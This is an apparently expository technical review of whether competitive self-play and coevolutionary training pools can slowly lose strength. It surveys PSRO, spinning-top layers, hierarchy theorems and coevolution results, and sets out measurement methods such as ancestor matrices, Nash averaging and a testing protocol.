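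*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) prevents the rise by changing how the mixture is chosen. Anytime PSRO looks for the mixture of pool strategies that loses least to its best counter in the full game, even if that counter is not yet in the pool. In the example, that mixture is 3/5 A and 2/5 B. B and C would each gain 0.6 against it, so exploitability falls from 1 to 0.6, and then to zero once C joins.

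When the pool grows, every old mixture is still available, so the best mixture over the larger pool can't be more exploitable than the best one before. In practice, though, Anytime PSRO adjusts the mixture while the new opponent is still training, and an imperfectly trained opponent may miss a weakness in the mixture. McAleer and colleagues found that exploitability fell steadily in Leduc poker, a very small poker game, and in random matrix games.

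The argument also needs a pool that never discards an agent. Klimenko's particles have no such protection. Ordinary PSRO also keeps its old agents, but it may give them no weight. In a game with many strategies, its pool could in principle become more exploitable with each new agent until a later one completes the cycle of strategies. A developer with a limited budget might stop before then.

### How large a pool must be

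Czarnecki and colleagues compare real games to spinning tops and derive a rule about pool size. In an idealised top, the strategies fall into layers, and every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one. A layer's height represents skill, and its width represents the number of strategies in it that beat one another in cycles.

If a pool contains a complete layer and a new agent beats every member of the pool, the new agent must come from a higher layer, so the pool has made progress. The agent can't belong to the complete layer, because it would have to beat itself, or to a lower layer, because agents there lose to every member of the complete layer. If the pool contains only part of a layer, a new agent that beats everyone in the pool may be another member of that same layer, and training can cycle.

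Beating every member is a strict requirement. In the earlier example of four champions, each newcomer had to beat only the reigning champion. If newcomers had been required to beat all previous champions, the third champion would have failed, because it loses to the first by 8 to 13.

A complete layer may be far too large for any pool. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains circles of at least 2^1000 strategies. Their proof uses strategies that identify themselves through their early moves, then win or lose on purpose according to an agreed plan. Nobody would play like that, but the rules allow it. The theorem is therefore more useful as an argument for keeping a varied pool around the current level of skill than as a way to choose the pool's size.

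Czarnecki and colleagues measure the shape of a game by computing an equilibrium mixture over a sample of agents. The agents in that mixture form the top layer. The researchers then remove these agents and repeat the procedure with the rest, and the sizes of the layers give the game's profile. This profile depends heavily on the sample. Cebra and Strang (2022) note in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity* that Go agents trained to explore a wide range of strategies beat one another in many cycles, while DeepMind's Go agents competed transitively. A narrow top may be a property of the game, or it may only mean that the strong agents in the sample resemble one another.

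*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) avoids the problem of artificial agents by analysing more than a billion human games from two online platforms, Lichess and FICS. The study measured the layers and counted rock-paper-scissors circles, and both methods gave the shape of a spinning top. Players tended to improve more slowly at the ratings where circles were most common. That agrees with the theory, but other things also change as players get better, so the data can't show that the circles slow their improvement.

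### Do strong competitors form circles or hierarchies?

Klimenko expects circles to become more important as competition goes on. He argues that competition removes strategies that are weak against everyone, while a strategy that is weak only against certain opponents is more likely to survive. The survivors have similar ranks, so their remaining differences are likely to be intransitive. He adds that a simple win or loss often depends on many criteria, and that combining several transitive criteria can produce a circle. He offers this to explain why intransitivity is common but doesn't prove it.

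Cebra and Strang reach nearly the opposite conclusion, and they have theorems. They describe each competitor by a list of numerical traits, x or y, and write f(x, y) for the advantage of x over y. Their main assumption is that f is smooth, so a small change in traits causes a small and regular change in advantage. Near a typical competitor z, the function is then approximately

f(x, y) ≈ r(x) - r(y) + (x - z)ᵀ H (y - z)

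where r is a local rating and the matrix H describes how different traits of the two competitors interact. A difference of ratings can't produce a circle. Only the last term can, and it shrinks faster than the ratings do as the competitors become more alike.

A small example makes this concrete. Give every competitor two traits and let the advantage of x over y be

(x₁ - y₁) + (x₁y₂ - x₂y₁)

The first bracket is a difference of ratings and the second is purely cyclic. If three competitors are equally spaced around a circle of radius 2 centred on (0, 0), their advantages over the next one around are about 6.5, 3.5 and 0.5, so they form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If the radius is 1, the advantages are about 2.4, 0.9 and -0.6. The third competitor now loses to the first, so the three form a hierarchy.

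Without the first bracket, the circle would survive at any radius. The same exception applies to a theorem in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024). The paper proves that the probability of a perfect hierarchy approaches 1 as competitors become more alike, provided the self-play gradient is nonzero where the population gathers. A nonzero gradient means that a small change in traits would improve a competitor's result against a copy of itself. If the gradient is zero, circles can persist however similar the competitors are.

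Self-play might settle at an equilibrium in the interior of the space of traits, where the gradient is zero. An equilibrium at the edge is more favourable because the gradient there can be nonzero, for example when runners have reached a physical limit on speed but would still gain from running faster. At an interior equilibrium with continuing mutations, the theory predicts that smaller mutations make the population more uniform but don't reduce the cyclic share of its results.

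Cebra and Strang tested the theory in simulations based on three classic two-by-two games. They measured one strategy's advantage over another by its chance of taking over a mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma, whose equilibrium is at the edge, the cyclic share quickly fell to zero. In the stag hunt, which also has an interior equilibrium, it settled at about 1%. In chicken, it rose at first and then fell to about 10%, but it stayed at about 40% when mutations were ten times larger. In further simulations using random payoff functions with many traits, the cyclic share fell to 6% by the end of the run, even when the initial population was perfectly intransitive.

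Klimenko's colour simulation falls outside these theorems because its rule isn't smooth. The rule compares two particles by counting the colours each has more of, and ignores the size of the differences, so circles are as common among similar particles as among very different ones. His risk-benefit rule is closer to the smooth case. It also produces circles near every point, but only among strategies whose benefits are almost equal, so a few very similar strategies picked at random would usually form a hierarchy.

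Even if the agents in a pool can be ranked today, successive agents can still form a circle over time. In the earlier risk-benefit example, each new strategy beats the one before it, but after ten steps the original beats the latest. Those two strategies are too different for Cebra and Strang's results to apply. Klimenko calls a population "currently transitive" if its present members can be ranked even though the wider rules contain circles.

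The two claims therefore conflict less than they seem to. For a converging pool, it is more useful to ask whether results change smoothly with the agents' traits and whether self-play still has a direction in which to improve. If both hold, the pool should be easy to rank from within, though that ranking doesn't measure how its members would do against their distant ancestors.

### Finding a good strategy and keeping it

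Benford and Lehre's two papers from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference are about coevolutionary algorithms, which evolve strategies by making them compete. These algorithms resemble a training pool more closely because they search a huge space and evaluate only a small part of it at a time.

The paper on diverse and challenging opponents analyses a game called Reciprocal LeadingOnes, which has n challenges. At each one, the challenger moves to one of two positions, and the responder must know the correct reply to both, although only one comes up in any game. A mistake lets the players swap roles, and whoever is the responder at the end wins.

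Benford and Lehre prove that an algorithm called Tournament UMDA finds a perfect strategy with high probability within about n² games, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee was about n⁵. The algorithm stores a probability for each possible reply, generates pairs of strategies from these probabilities, and shifts the probabilities towards the winners' choices. An added mutation step pushes undecided replies back towards even odds, so that the population doesn't settle them by chance before they matter. In experiments, this step cut the average number of games from about 106,000 to 55,000.

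An evolutionary algorithm that evaluates its strategies only against uniformly random opponents almost certainly needs exponential time on the same game. A random opponent gives the wrong reply half the time, so a player who makes an early mistake will usually get the responder's role back. The mistake affects the result only if the opponent then answers every remaining challenge correctly, and the chance of that halves with each additional challenge. A varied set of opponents is therefore not enough if they're too weak to punish mistakes.

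These results concern finding a good strategy. In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Benford and Lehre (2025) study whether an algorithm keeps one. At a strict Nash equilibrium, any player who changes strategy while the others keep theirs does worse. The algorithm evolves two competing populations of equal size. To create each new generation, it repeatedly selects a pair of parents, one from each population, and copies both, possibly with mutations. The new generation completely replaces the old one.

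The equilibrium is stable at level γ if, once at least a share γ of all possible pairs between the two populations is at the equilibrium, the share almost certainly stays above γ for a time that grows exponentially with population size. Let q be the probability that mutation leaves a selected pair unchanged. If q is less than γ, no selection method can guarantee this stability in a broad class of games where strategies are bit strings and the solution is unique.

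For an algorithm called PDCoEA, which chooses between two sampled pairs, a unique strict equilibrium is stable if

q > 1 / (3√γ - 2γ)²

The requirement is weakest at γ = 9/16, where q must exceed 64/81, or about 0.79. If mutation flips each bit of a long string independently, that allows an average of about 0.12 flips per copy. The bound can't be improved for the whole class, because Benford and Lehre construct games in which the equilibrium is not stable below it. If q is less than 1/4, which corresponds to an average of more than about 0.69 flips per copy, the equilibrium soon almost disappears in every game in the class.

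When γ is 1/4 or less, the formula requires a probability of at least 1, so it provides no guarantee. An algorithm may discover the equilibrium and lose it before enough copies exist. Benford and Lehre tested PDCoEA and a second algorithm on three zero-sum games, with populations of 10,000 and 25 runs per setting. In every case, the observed boundary between keeping and losing the equilibrium lay between the proven limits. The boundary differed from game to game, so the general limits are only a rough guide for any one game.

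They also connect stability to regret in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. If an algorithm finds the equilibrium reasonably quickly from any starting point and then keeps it, the long-run regret of its chosen strategies falls exponentially with population size.

A population that loses its equilibrium in this way gets weaker because the algorithm discards the parents and makes too many faulty copies. This is erosive degradation, and saving the old strategies would prevent it. The loss isn't caused by a cycle of strategies that beat one another, because in a symmetric zero-sum game, a strategy at a strict equilibrium beats every other strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no strict equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

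### Where slow degradation remains possible

The table sorts the results by whether they exclude a slow loss of strength in a pool whose stronger side always wins.

| Result | Bearing on slow degradation | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anytime PSRO | Forbids a rise in exploitability | The pool keeps every agent, and best responses are exact |
| Spinning-top layers | Forbid a fall to a lower layer | The pool holds a complete layer, and newcomers beat every member |
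| Recurrence | Forbids permanent loss, allows temporary loss | Fixed strategies, continuous time |
| Learning in finite steps | Allows the current mixture to become more exploitable | Rock-paper-scissors and similar games |
| Ordinary PSRO | Allows exploitability to rise before it falls | The mixture considers only opponents already in the pool |
| Convergence of averages | Silent about the latest agent | Low regret |
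| Hierarchy among similar competitors | Silent about changes over time | Smooth results, nonzero self-play gradient |
| Benford and Lehre's theorems | Silent about loss through circles | A particular game, or a strict equilibrium |

The guarantees against loss depend on remembering old opponents or on a fixed set of strategies. None covers a pool that discards old agents, accepts newcomers for beating the current members, and keeps discovering new strategies in a game where strategies can beat one another in a circle. But no theorem here proves that such a pool must degrade.

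## How to measure whether a pool is losing strength

No theorem settles whether a pool that discards old agents gets weaker, so developers have to measure it. The easiest measures to get are the newest agent's win rate against its recent opponents and a rating computed from those games, but both can rise while the pool gets weaker.

### Why the usual signals fail

A pool's average result against itself can't show whether the pool is losing strength, because one member's win is another's loss and the average is always 50%. Scores between two separate populations are hardly more informative, as Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain with predator and prey robots in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. If the predators' score stays flat, both sides may be standing still or improving equally fast, and if it rises, the prey may have got worse.

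Matches between the new pool and the old one seem more informative. However, Klimenko proves in his Proposition D1 that selection never makes a population do worse against its previous self, whatever the rules. Let f(A) be the share of strategy A, and let R*(A) be its current ranking, meaning its wins minus losses against the whole population as it stands. Selection alone makes f(A) grow at the rate λR*(A)f(A), where λ is a constant. If all members are equally likely to compete, the new population's average result against the old one after a short time dt is

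λ dt Σ f(A) R*(A)²

The old population scores exactly zero against itself. Selection moves weight from members with negative rankings to members with positive ones, and because the squares can't be negative, the new population scores at least zero against the old one.

A population can beat its predecessor and still do worse against other opponents. In the earlier example of half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, one step of selection raised paper's share to 0.25625 and lowered scissors' share to 0.24375. The new mixture scores about +0.003 against the old one, but it scores only about 0.244 against a reference group of scissors players, where the old mixture scored 0.25.

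The proposition leaves out luck and mutations, and mutations usually make the result worse. It still implies that selection tends to produce wins over the previous pool whether or not the pool is making lasting progress, so those wins are poor evidence of such progress. Klimenko warned in 2012 that an apparent improvement under intransitive rules may later turn out to be a loss.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, have a related weakness. A player rated D points above its opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400)) per game, which is 64% for a 100-point lead. After each game, the program moves both ratings towards values that would have predicted the result better.

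In the following invented example, each new agent has 50 points less skill than its predecessor but plays the style that counters it, which adds 150 points. The new agent therefore wins 64% of their games. The program rates each agent only by its games against its predecessor. The fixed group contains one agent of each style, all with the first agent's skill.

| Agent | Style | Elo rating | Win rate against the fixed group |
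|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1000 | 50% |
| 2 | Paper | 1100 | 44% |
| 3 | Scissors | 1200 | 37% |
| 4 | Rock | 1300 | 32% |
| 7 | Rock | 1600 | 17% |

According to the ratings, agent 7 should beat agent 1 in 97% of games. It would actually win about 15%, because both play rock and agent 1 has 300 points more skill. The ratings are wrong because the two agents never played each other. Games against old checkpoints would correct much of the error, but no number of games would let a single rating per agent represent a cycle in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

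### Comparing checkpoints with their ancestors

The obvious way to check whether a pool is losing strength is to play old and new checkpoints against each other. Miconi and Channon describe several ways to do this in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. A CIAO ("current individual against ancestral opponents") plot, introduced by Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller in 1995, shows how the best agent of each generation does against the best opponents of every earlier generation. A master tournament, from Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, also includes opponents from later generations, so it covers every pairing of generations.

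For a single pool, this square is a matrix in which every checkpoint plays every other. It needs N(N - 1)/2 pairings, or 1,225 for 50 checkpoints, and each pairing may take thousands of games. Miconi and Channon sampled about one in ten of 500 generations, which gave a 50-by-50 grid with a hundredth of the pairings. Sampling misses short-lived changes but keeps long trends, and they found the smaller grid easier to read than the full square.

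To see whether agents are improving, one has to test agents of different ages against the same opponent. If a newer agent fails against an opponent that its ancestor could beat, progress has been interrupted. In one of Miconi and Channon's runs, this happened when a specialist displaced a champion that could have beaten every later opponent.

A break doesn't show what caused it. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) gives the example of a robot that learns to dodge left. When its opponent adapts, the robot learns to dodge right instead and loses the old skill. A robot that learned to dodge right as well could still dodge both ways. The first robot's loss may be simple forgetting, but in a matrix it looks like any other break.

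The dominance tournament, also by Stanley and Miikkulainen, takes much less computation. The first champion is dominant by definition, and each later champion is dominant only if it beats every earlier dominant champion. In the earlier example of four champions, only the first two are dominant, because the third and fourth both lose to the first.

The list stops growing at the second champion. This is a useful warning, but the list would look the same if the pool's strength had stayed constant. The list also counts the second champion as an advance, although that champion is less skilled than the first. Miconi and Channon note that an agent outside the list may be able to beat the current dominant one, and that it is unclear how well such a short list represents a whole run.

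### Past opponents and unseen opponents

A perfect record against ancestors doesn't prove that a pool is getting stronger overall. Miconi (2007) argues in *The Road to Everywhere* that historical progress (improvement against past opponents) can even lead away from global progress (improvement against all possible opponents), because training may discard agents that do worse against past opponents but better overall.

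Suppose a game has 100 possible opponents, ten of which have appeared in training. Agent A beats six of those ten and 70 of the other 90, while agent B beats nine of the ten but only 40 of the other 90. Replacing A with B is historical progress because B beats more of the opponents seen in training, but it reduces the total number of opponents beaten from 76 to 49.

*Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (Miconi, 2009) argues that treating progress against past opponents as general progress amounts to using the training set as a test set. An agent trained against old checkpoints has already practised on the opponents used to test it. The criticism applies to CIAO plots, master tournaments and dominance tournaments.

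However, Miconi reports a result by Sevan Ficici that historical progress does guarantee global progress under some criteria for what makes an agent better, including Nash equilibrium but not average score. The guarantee requires that the program never discard any information and compare old and new agents against every opponent met so far. Meeting these requirements soon takes too many computing resources, and the guarantee doesn't cover pools that discard agents, which are the ones most at risk.

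Simione and Nolfi turned both ideas into statistical tests, using populations saved every 10,000 generations. For historical progress, they looked for the most recent earlier opponents against which a generation's agents did significantly better than against their contemporaries. For global progress, they tested agents from different generations against opponents from the last generation, and looked for the most recent earlier agents that did significantly worse than those of a given generation.

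The historical test keeps the agents the same and changes the opponents. A positive result therefore shows that the opponents have become harder for those agents, which isn't quite the same as the agents having improved. The global test changes the agents and measures their improvement directly. However, both tests are one-tailed and detect only progress, so a pool that stands still and a pool that gets weaker would both score zero. Detecting degradation requires testing for a decline as well.

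Opponents from a separate training run are a stronger test than opponents from later generations of the same run. The agent has faced neither, but the later generations descend from opponents that adapted to its lineage. Miconi and Channon found that some champions with equally perfect records in their own run scored very differently against opponents from other runs.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) uses a related "cross-test" to compare training methods. The test takes one champion from each of ten runs per method. One method's champions play opponents produced by another method and opponents produced by their own, and the score is the first result minus the second. Because the same champions play both sets of opponents, a positive score means that the other method's opponents are easier for them.

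Cross-tests multiply the compute needed for training, which may make them impractical for the largest systems. They can also miss shared weaknesses, since runs of the same algorithm may all neglect the same strategies.

### Outside opponents and trained attackers

Frozen opponents from outside the pool can partly fill that gap. They might be scripted programs, agents trained by other methods or human players. The developer saves them before training starts, keeps them out of the pool and records every checkpoint's win rate against them.

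Testing each checkpoint against a fixed reference group takes little compute, because the number of pairings grows only in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The main weakness of this method is the choice of opponents. Klimenko warns that a poorly chosen reference group can make degradation look like escalation. The group should therefore contain styles that the current pool lacks, such as the cautious strategies in his simulation of risk and benefit. It also needs strong members, because if a checkpoint already wins 99% of its games, its win rate can hardly rise and may barely fall even after a considerable loss of skill.

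A more thorough test is to train a new opponent, or attacker, against each frozen checkpoint to estimate its exploitability, as McDonald and colleagues did in *FootsiesGym* (2026). An attacker can reveal weaknesses that no existing opponent exploits. Outside researchers used this method to find serious weaknesses in strong Go programs.

Exploitability can be compared across checkpoints only if the attackers trained against each one use the same algorithm, training budget and number of training runs from scratch. Otherwise a measured rise may only mean that the later attackers were better. The attackers should also play the other checkpoints. If an attacker trained against a late checkpoint beats the early ones just as easily, the early ones already had the weakness and the pool hasn't lost strength.

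Exploitability is also a coarse measure in some games. In rock-paper-scissors, every agent that always makes the same choice has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, so a pool of such agents can't get any worse on this measure. When attackers always win in the end, it is more informative to measure how much training they need to reach a fixed win rate, such as 60%.

### Comparing whole pools

So far the measures rate one agent at a time. Relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in their paper on open-ended learning, compares two pools. Let A be the matrix of results between the agents of pool P and those of pool Q. Each side chooses a mixture of its own agents, p or q, and the measure is

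v(P, Q) = max over p, min over q, of pᵀAq

This is P's average result when both sides choose their best mixtures. Suppose an early pool contains a rock, a paper and a scissors player of skill 10, and a late pool contains the same styles at skill 8. As in the example of the four champions, countering the opponent's style adds 3 points and the higher total wins. Each late agent beats one early agent and loses to the other two. The best mixture for either side uses all three styles equally, which gives the late pool a result of -1/3.

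Both pools in the comparison must cover the range of styles. If the early pool contained only the rock player and the late pool only the paper player, the result would be +1, and the decline would look like progress. The late pool must also leave out old agents. Adding an agent to P can never reduce v(P, Q), because the player choosing from P can ignore it, so a late pool that keeps the early agents can't show a loss even if every recent agent is weak. A fair comparison might match the last ten checkpoints against ten fixed early ones.

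The measure does not cover opponents outside the two pools. It also lets a few good agents make up for many bad ones. That is appropriate if the developer can choose which agents to release, but not if only the newest one counts.

### Separating skill from circles

An all-against-all matrix can also be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The split works best on a scale where advantages add up, such as Elo points. In the rating example, agent 2 leads agent 1 by 100 points, agent 3 leads agent 2 by 100, and agent 1 leads agent 3 by 250.

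1. Average each agent's leads over the three agents, counting zero against itself. This gives ratings of 50, 0 and -50.
2. Take the differences between the ratings as the transitive part. They favour agent 1 over agent 2 by 50 points, agent 2 over agent 3 by 50, and agent 1 over agent 3 by 100.
3. Subtract the transitive part from the actual leads. What remains is a circle in which agent 2 leads agent 1, agent 3 leads agent 2 and agent 1 leads agent 3, each by 150 points.

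The split recovers the exact values used to build the example, a skill loss of 50 points per step and a style advantage of 150 points. The circle accounts for 82% of the sum of squared leads in the matrix.

Real results contain noise, and most of it ends up in the cyclic part. A matrix for N agents has N(N - 1)/2 separate pairings, but the ratings can account for only N - 1 independent quantities. If the noise is equal and independent in every pairing, a share of (N - 2)/N goes into the cyclic part, or 96% for 50 agents. To judge whether the cycles are real, the developer should simulate the same number of games using only the transitive ratings and see how large a cyclic part appears by chance. Even if the cycles are real and large, they don't show that the pool is getting weaker.

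The ratings in step 1 depend on which agents are in the matrix. Adding a second scissors player to a pool of one rock, one paper and one scissors player raises rock's average result from 0 to 1/4, although rock hasn't changed. Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and other DeepMind researchers proposed in 2018, removes this effect. It treats the matrix as a game, finds the most evenly spread equilibrium mixture of agents, and rates each agent by its average result against that mixture. Copies of an agent share its weight in the mixture, so all three styles keep a rating of zero.

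Nash averaging rates the seven agents of the rating example at 0, 0, 0, -150, -150, -150 and -300, whereas their Elo ratings rose from 1000 to 1600. The equilibrium consists of the first three agents, with weights of 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, and every later agent does worse against that mixture. The method doesn't detect the loss of skill among the first three, because every agent in the equilibrium gets a rating of exactly zero. For the same reason, it can't reveal a decline if a developer applies it separately to each current pool, whose best agents always get zero. The developer has to rate old and new checkpoints together.

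*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this protection against copies to games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum, so it is relevant to evaluations that compare many models on many tasks. Its ratings are still relative to the chosen set of competitors, so that set must include the ancestors.

### A warning signal from inside the pool

Klimenko proposes a measure called the evolutionary intransitivity parameter, Ω, which compares two rankings of the current population. It needs no outside opponents or old checkpoints.

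The primary ranking R* is each member's wins minus losses against everyone. For the secondary ranking R**, one pretends that a member with a higher primary ranking always beats a member with a lower one, and works out wins minus losses again from these imaginary results. If the population contains no circles, the imaginary results equal the real ones and the rankings agree. Ω is the typical gap between them:

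Ω = √( Σ f(A) [R*(A) - R**(A)]² )

where f(A) is again each member's share. Plotting one ranking against the other also shows whether the circles lie among the strong members, the weak ones or both.

In Klimenko's simulation of risk and benefit, the intransitivity measure Ω stayed small most of the time, and the population looked almost transitive. Ω rose as the benefit approached its peak, before the population collapsed. He concludes that rising intransitivity is a sign of imminent collapse. This is promising because everything else about the population looked good at that point. But the sign appears late, after the risk has built up, and one simulated system can't establish how often Ω would rise without a collapse.

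Ω can also miss circular matchups entirely. In a population with equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, every member has a primary ranking of zero. The imaginary contests are then all draws, so the secondary rankings are also zero, and Ω is 0 even though the matchups are completely circular.

A tiny change in the shares can change Ω a lot. With 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, the primary rankings are 0 for rock, 0.01 for paper and -0.01 for scissors. The imaginary contests turn these small differences into outright wins, so the secondary rankings become 0, 0.67 and -0.67, and Ω jumps to about 0.54.

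Klimenko recommends changing the weights by small random amounts to break ties. That fixes the blind spot, but the jump in Ω shows how sensitive it is to near-ties. In a large pool of equally good agents, where luck alone decides who comes out ahead in each pairing, the primary rankings are all close to zero while the secondary ones spread evenly from -1 to 1. Ω then approaches 0.58 without any real circles. A training pool often contains many similar checkpoints, so a high Ω means little until the developer compares it with the value that noise alone would produce.

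### A protocol for a training pool

Researchers have to plan a convincing test before training starts. The program should save checkpoints at regular intervals, including agents that the pool later discards, because without the discarded agents nobody can reconstruct which opponents the pool could once beat. It should also record which opponents each agent trained against, in what proportions, and the result of every match that decided a replacement.

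The developer should then fix the reference groups and their weights in advance. If matchups go in circles, someone who searches long enough can probably find one group that shows progress and another that shows decline. Three groups serve different purposes:

- early checkpoints from the same run, to detect lost abilities;
- final agents from separate runs and other training methods, balanced across the known styles, as the main test of strength;
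- attackers trained with an equal budget against early and late checkpoints, to look for new weaknesses.

The number of games depends on the size of the fall that matters. To detect a fall in win rate from p₁ = 50% to p₂ = 48%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, each of the two checkpoints needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)² ≈ 9,800 games

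against the same group. If the developer makes 20 such comparisons and wants a 5% risk of any false alarm among them, the number rises to about 18,700. The games must be independent. Two agents that play without randomness from a fixed starting position would repeat one game thousands of times, so the starting positions have to vary.

Testing whether a pool tends to lose strength requires several training runs, because a decline in one run may be an accident of that run, no matter how many games are used to measure it. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability that six runs would all show a fall would be 1/64.

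A pool can also lose strength because weaker agents win selection matches by luck. Suppose a newcomer must win more than 55% of its games against the agent it would replace. A newcomer whose true win rate is only 48% will pass a 100-game match about 7% of the time and a 400-game match about 0.2% of the time. If weaker agents often get through this way, any decline may be erosive. Many programs hold no such matches and just keep updating the agent, so the developer has to play each checkpoint against its predecessor afterwards to find out whether the newer one actually beats the older one.

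A positive finding of competitive degradation would have to meet all of these conditions:

1. The early, rapid gains are over, and the pool is changing only slowly.
2. In long replays, the new agents do beat the ones they replaced.
3. Later agents do worse against the balanced outside group, by at least the margin fixed in advance, and the fall recurs in separate runs.
4. The matchups contain circles that noise can't explain.
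5. The decline continues when selection matches are long enough to make mistakes rare.

Conditions 2 and 3 do not imply condition 4, because win rates can fall without a circle. Suppose that B beats A in 51% of games and C in 60%, while A beats C in 90%. B does worse than A against C, but the three still form a hierarchy, with B first, A second and C last. To check for circles, the developer can count each pairing as a single win for whichever agent takes most of the games. If no pairings are tied, and B beats A but has fewer of these wins than A against the reference group, then the group must contain an agent C that loses to A and beats B, which completes a circle. Pairings close to 50% need extra games before they can count as evidence.

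A branching experiment would test the cause of a decline. Klimenko split one simulated population into two branches with different rules. A developer could do the same with a pool of agents, keeping the rules of chess fixed and varying the rule for admission. Starting from the same checkpoint, one branch would accept newcomers that beat the current agents, and the other would also require them to beat a varied archive of discarded agents. If only the first branch declines, the lack of archived opponents is probably responsible.

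### Telling the outcomes apart

The table lists the pattern we would expect from each outcome under these tests. A real pool may show several of these patterns at once.

| Outcome | New agent against its predecessor | Balanced outside group | Old checkpoints | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | About 50% | Level | Level | Further training changes little |
| Cycling | Above 50% | Level | Wins and losses alternate with age | Earlier strategies return |
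| Forgetting | 50% or more | Falls against types missing from training | Loses to those types | Brief practice against them restores the skill |
| Erosive degradation | Often below 50% in long replays | Falls | Loses to many | Longer selection matches or better storage stop the fall |
| Competitive degradation | Above 50% | Falls, perhaps until another style takes over | Loses to distant ancestors | The fall continues with longer selection matches |

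Forgetting and competitive degradation are the hardest to tell apart, because an archive of old opponents might prevent both. The best clue is how many kinds of opponent the agent has become weaker against. The robot that forgot how to dodge left does worse against one kind of opponent and may have improved against the rest. The late agents in the rating example do worse than earlier ones against all three styles, including the one they counter.

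Cycling can also resemble repeated degradation. When agents are tested against a balanced group, an ordinary cycle should produce a fairly level strength curve, while one of Klimenko's leaping cycles should produce a series of slow declines and sudden recoveries. Checkpoints must therefore be much more frequent than takeovers. If the program saves one only after each new style has taken over, the record will contain only strong agents and miss the declines between them.

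## Controlled experiments with coevolving agents

In a large training run, nobody knows exactly how strong an agent is, so a slow loss of strength is hard to prove. Researchers in evolutionary computation have avoided this problem by inventing games so simple that they can measure an agent's quality directly. They have also run long experiments on coevolution, in which agents survive or disappear depending on their results against other evolving agents. None of these studies was designed to find competitive degradation, but several come close to testing for it.

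### The number game

About ten years before Klimenko's simulations, Watson and Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) defined three games in which each player is a number or a list of numbers. Higher numbers are better, and their value is the player's objective fitness. Subjective fitness is the player's score against the opponents it meets. For the simplest game, *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) defines it as the number of opponents in a sample with lower objective fitness. A 60 therefore gets the maximum score against a sample of 50s and zero against a sample of 70s. The gap between objective and subjective fitness changes during a run, as *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) points out, and selection depends only on subjective fitness.

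In the university lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II*, Noble describes Watson and Pollack's experiments. Two populations of 25 players held whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each player met 15 members of the other population. Both populations climbed to the maximum, although selection never used the objective values.

In the intransitive version, each player has several numbers, and the number on which the two players are closest decides the contest. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give the exact rule for two numbers. Player (x₁, y₁) loses to (x₂, y₂) if

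|x₁ - x₂| < |y₁ - y₂| and x₁ < x₂, or |x₁ - x₂| > |y₁ - y₂| and y₁ < y₂

A player that is higher on both numbers always wins, so players can improve by raising both. But successive winners can also get weaker. Suppose the champion is (7, 6) and the challengers are (4, 7), (5, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 2), in that order. The first challenger wins because the second numbers are closer and 7 is more than 6. The next wins because the first numbers are closer and 5 is more than 4. Every challenger beats the champion before it, while the total of the two numbers falls from 13 to 11, 9, 7 and then 5. The original champion would easily beat the last one because it is higher on both numbers.

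Noble reports that populations with ten numbers per player got worse under this kind of rule. He writes that subjective and objective fitness ended up opposed, and that the decline was "not genetic drift", meaning that chance alone didn't cause it.

This is probably competitive degradation, but the evidence doesn't show that the populations had already settled into a near-steady state, as the full definition requires. The rule lets the stronger side win every contest, the matchups are intransitive, and strength fell on a sensible scale, since a player with the maximum on all ten numbers can't lose to anyone. Sampling could also have contributed to the fall, because a player's score depends on which opponents it meets. Watson and Pollack summarise the results as oscillation and failure, not as a steady decline.

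Bucci and Pollack prove in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* that a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles the artificial-looking number game, because the players can be placed in an ordered space with several dimensions. The proof doesn't imply that ordinary games decide contests by a rule as perverse as the number game's.

### When winning steps lead backwards

Funes and Pujals worked out mathematically where a succession of winning strategies ends up. Their simplest algorithm is a training pool of one agent with no memory. It generates a random mutant of the current strategy and replaces the strategy whenever the mutant wins. In the games they study, the winner depends only on the direction from one strategy to the other, so the average change from a strategy to a winning mutant is the same whatever the current strategy is.

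The outcome depends on that average step. If the average step would produce a strategy that beats the original, the line improves at a constant average speed. If the average step is zero, the line wanders at random. If the average step would produce a strategy that loses to the original, later generations lose to earlier ones with a probability that approaches 1.

The two-number game belongs to the first group. Suppose mutants are spread evenly within a distance of 1 from their parent. The rule then implies that half of the winning mutants have a lower total than the parent, by about 0.35 on average, while the other half have a higher total, by about 0.85, so the line improves. Watson and Pollack's populations may have fared worse because they had ten numbers. With ten, a challenger can win while ahead on one number and behind on nine, so many harmful mutations can accumulate.

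Funes and Pujals call the last group deceptive. As an invented example, let each strategy be a point on a map. Mutants to the northwest and southwest of their parent win, except within 10 degrees of due west, where they lose. Mutants in the opposite directions have the opposite results. Most winning mutants are therefore west of their parents, some to the north and some to the south. The northward and southward moves cancel out over many replacements, so the latest strategy tends to end up almost due west of the original, where strategies lose to it. With the same mutations as before, the latest strategy has roughly a 67% chance of losing to the original after 100 replacements, and more than a 99% chance after 1,000.

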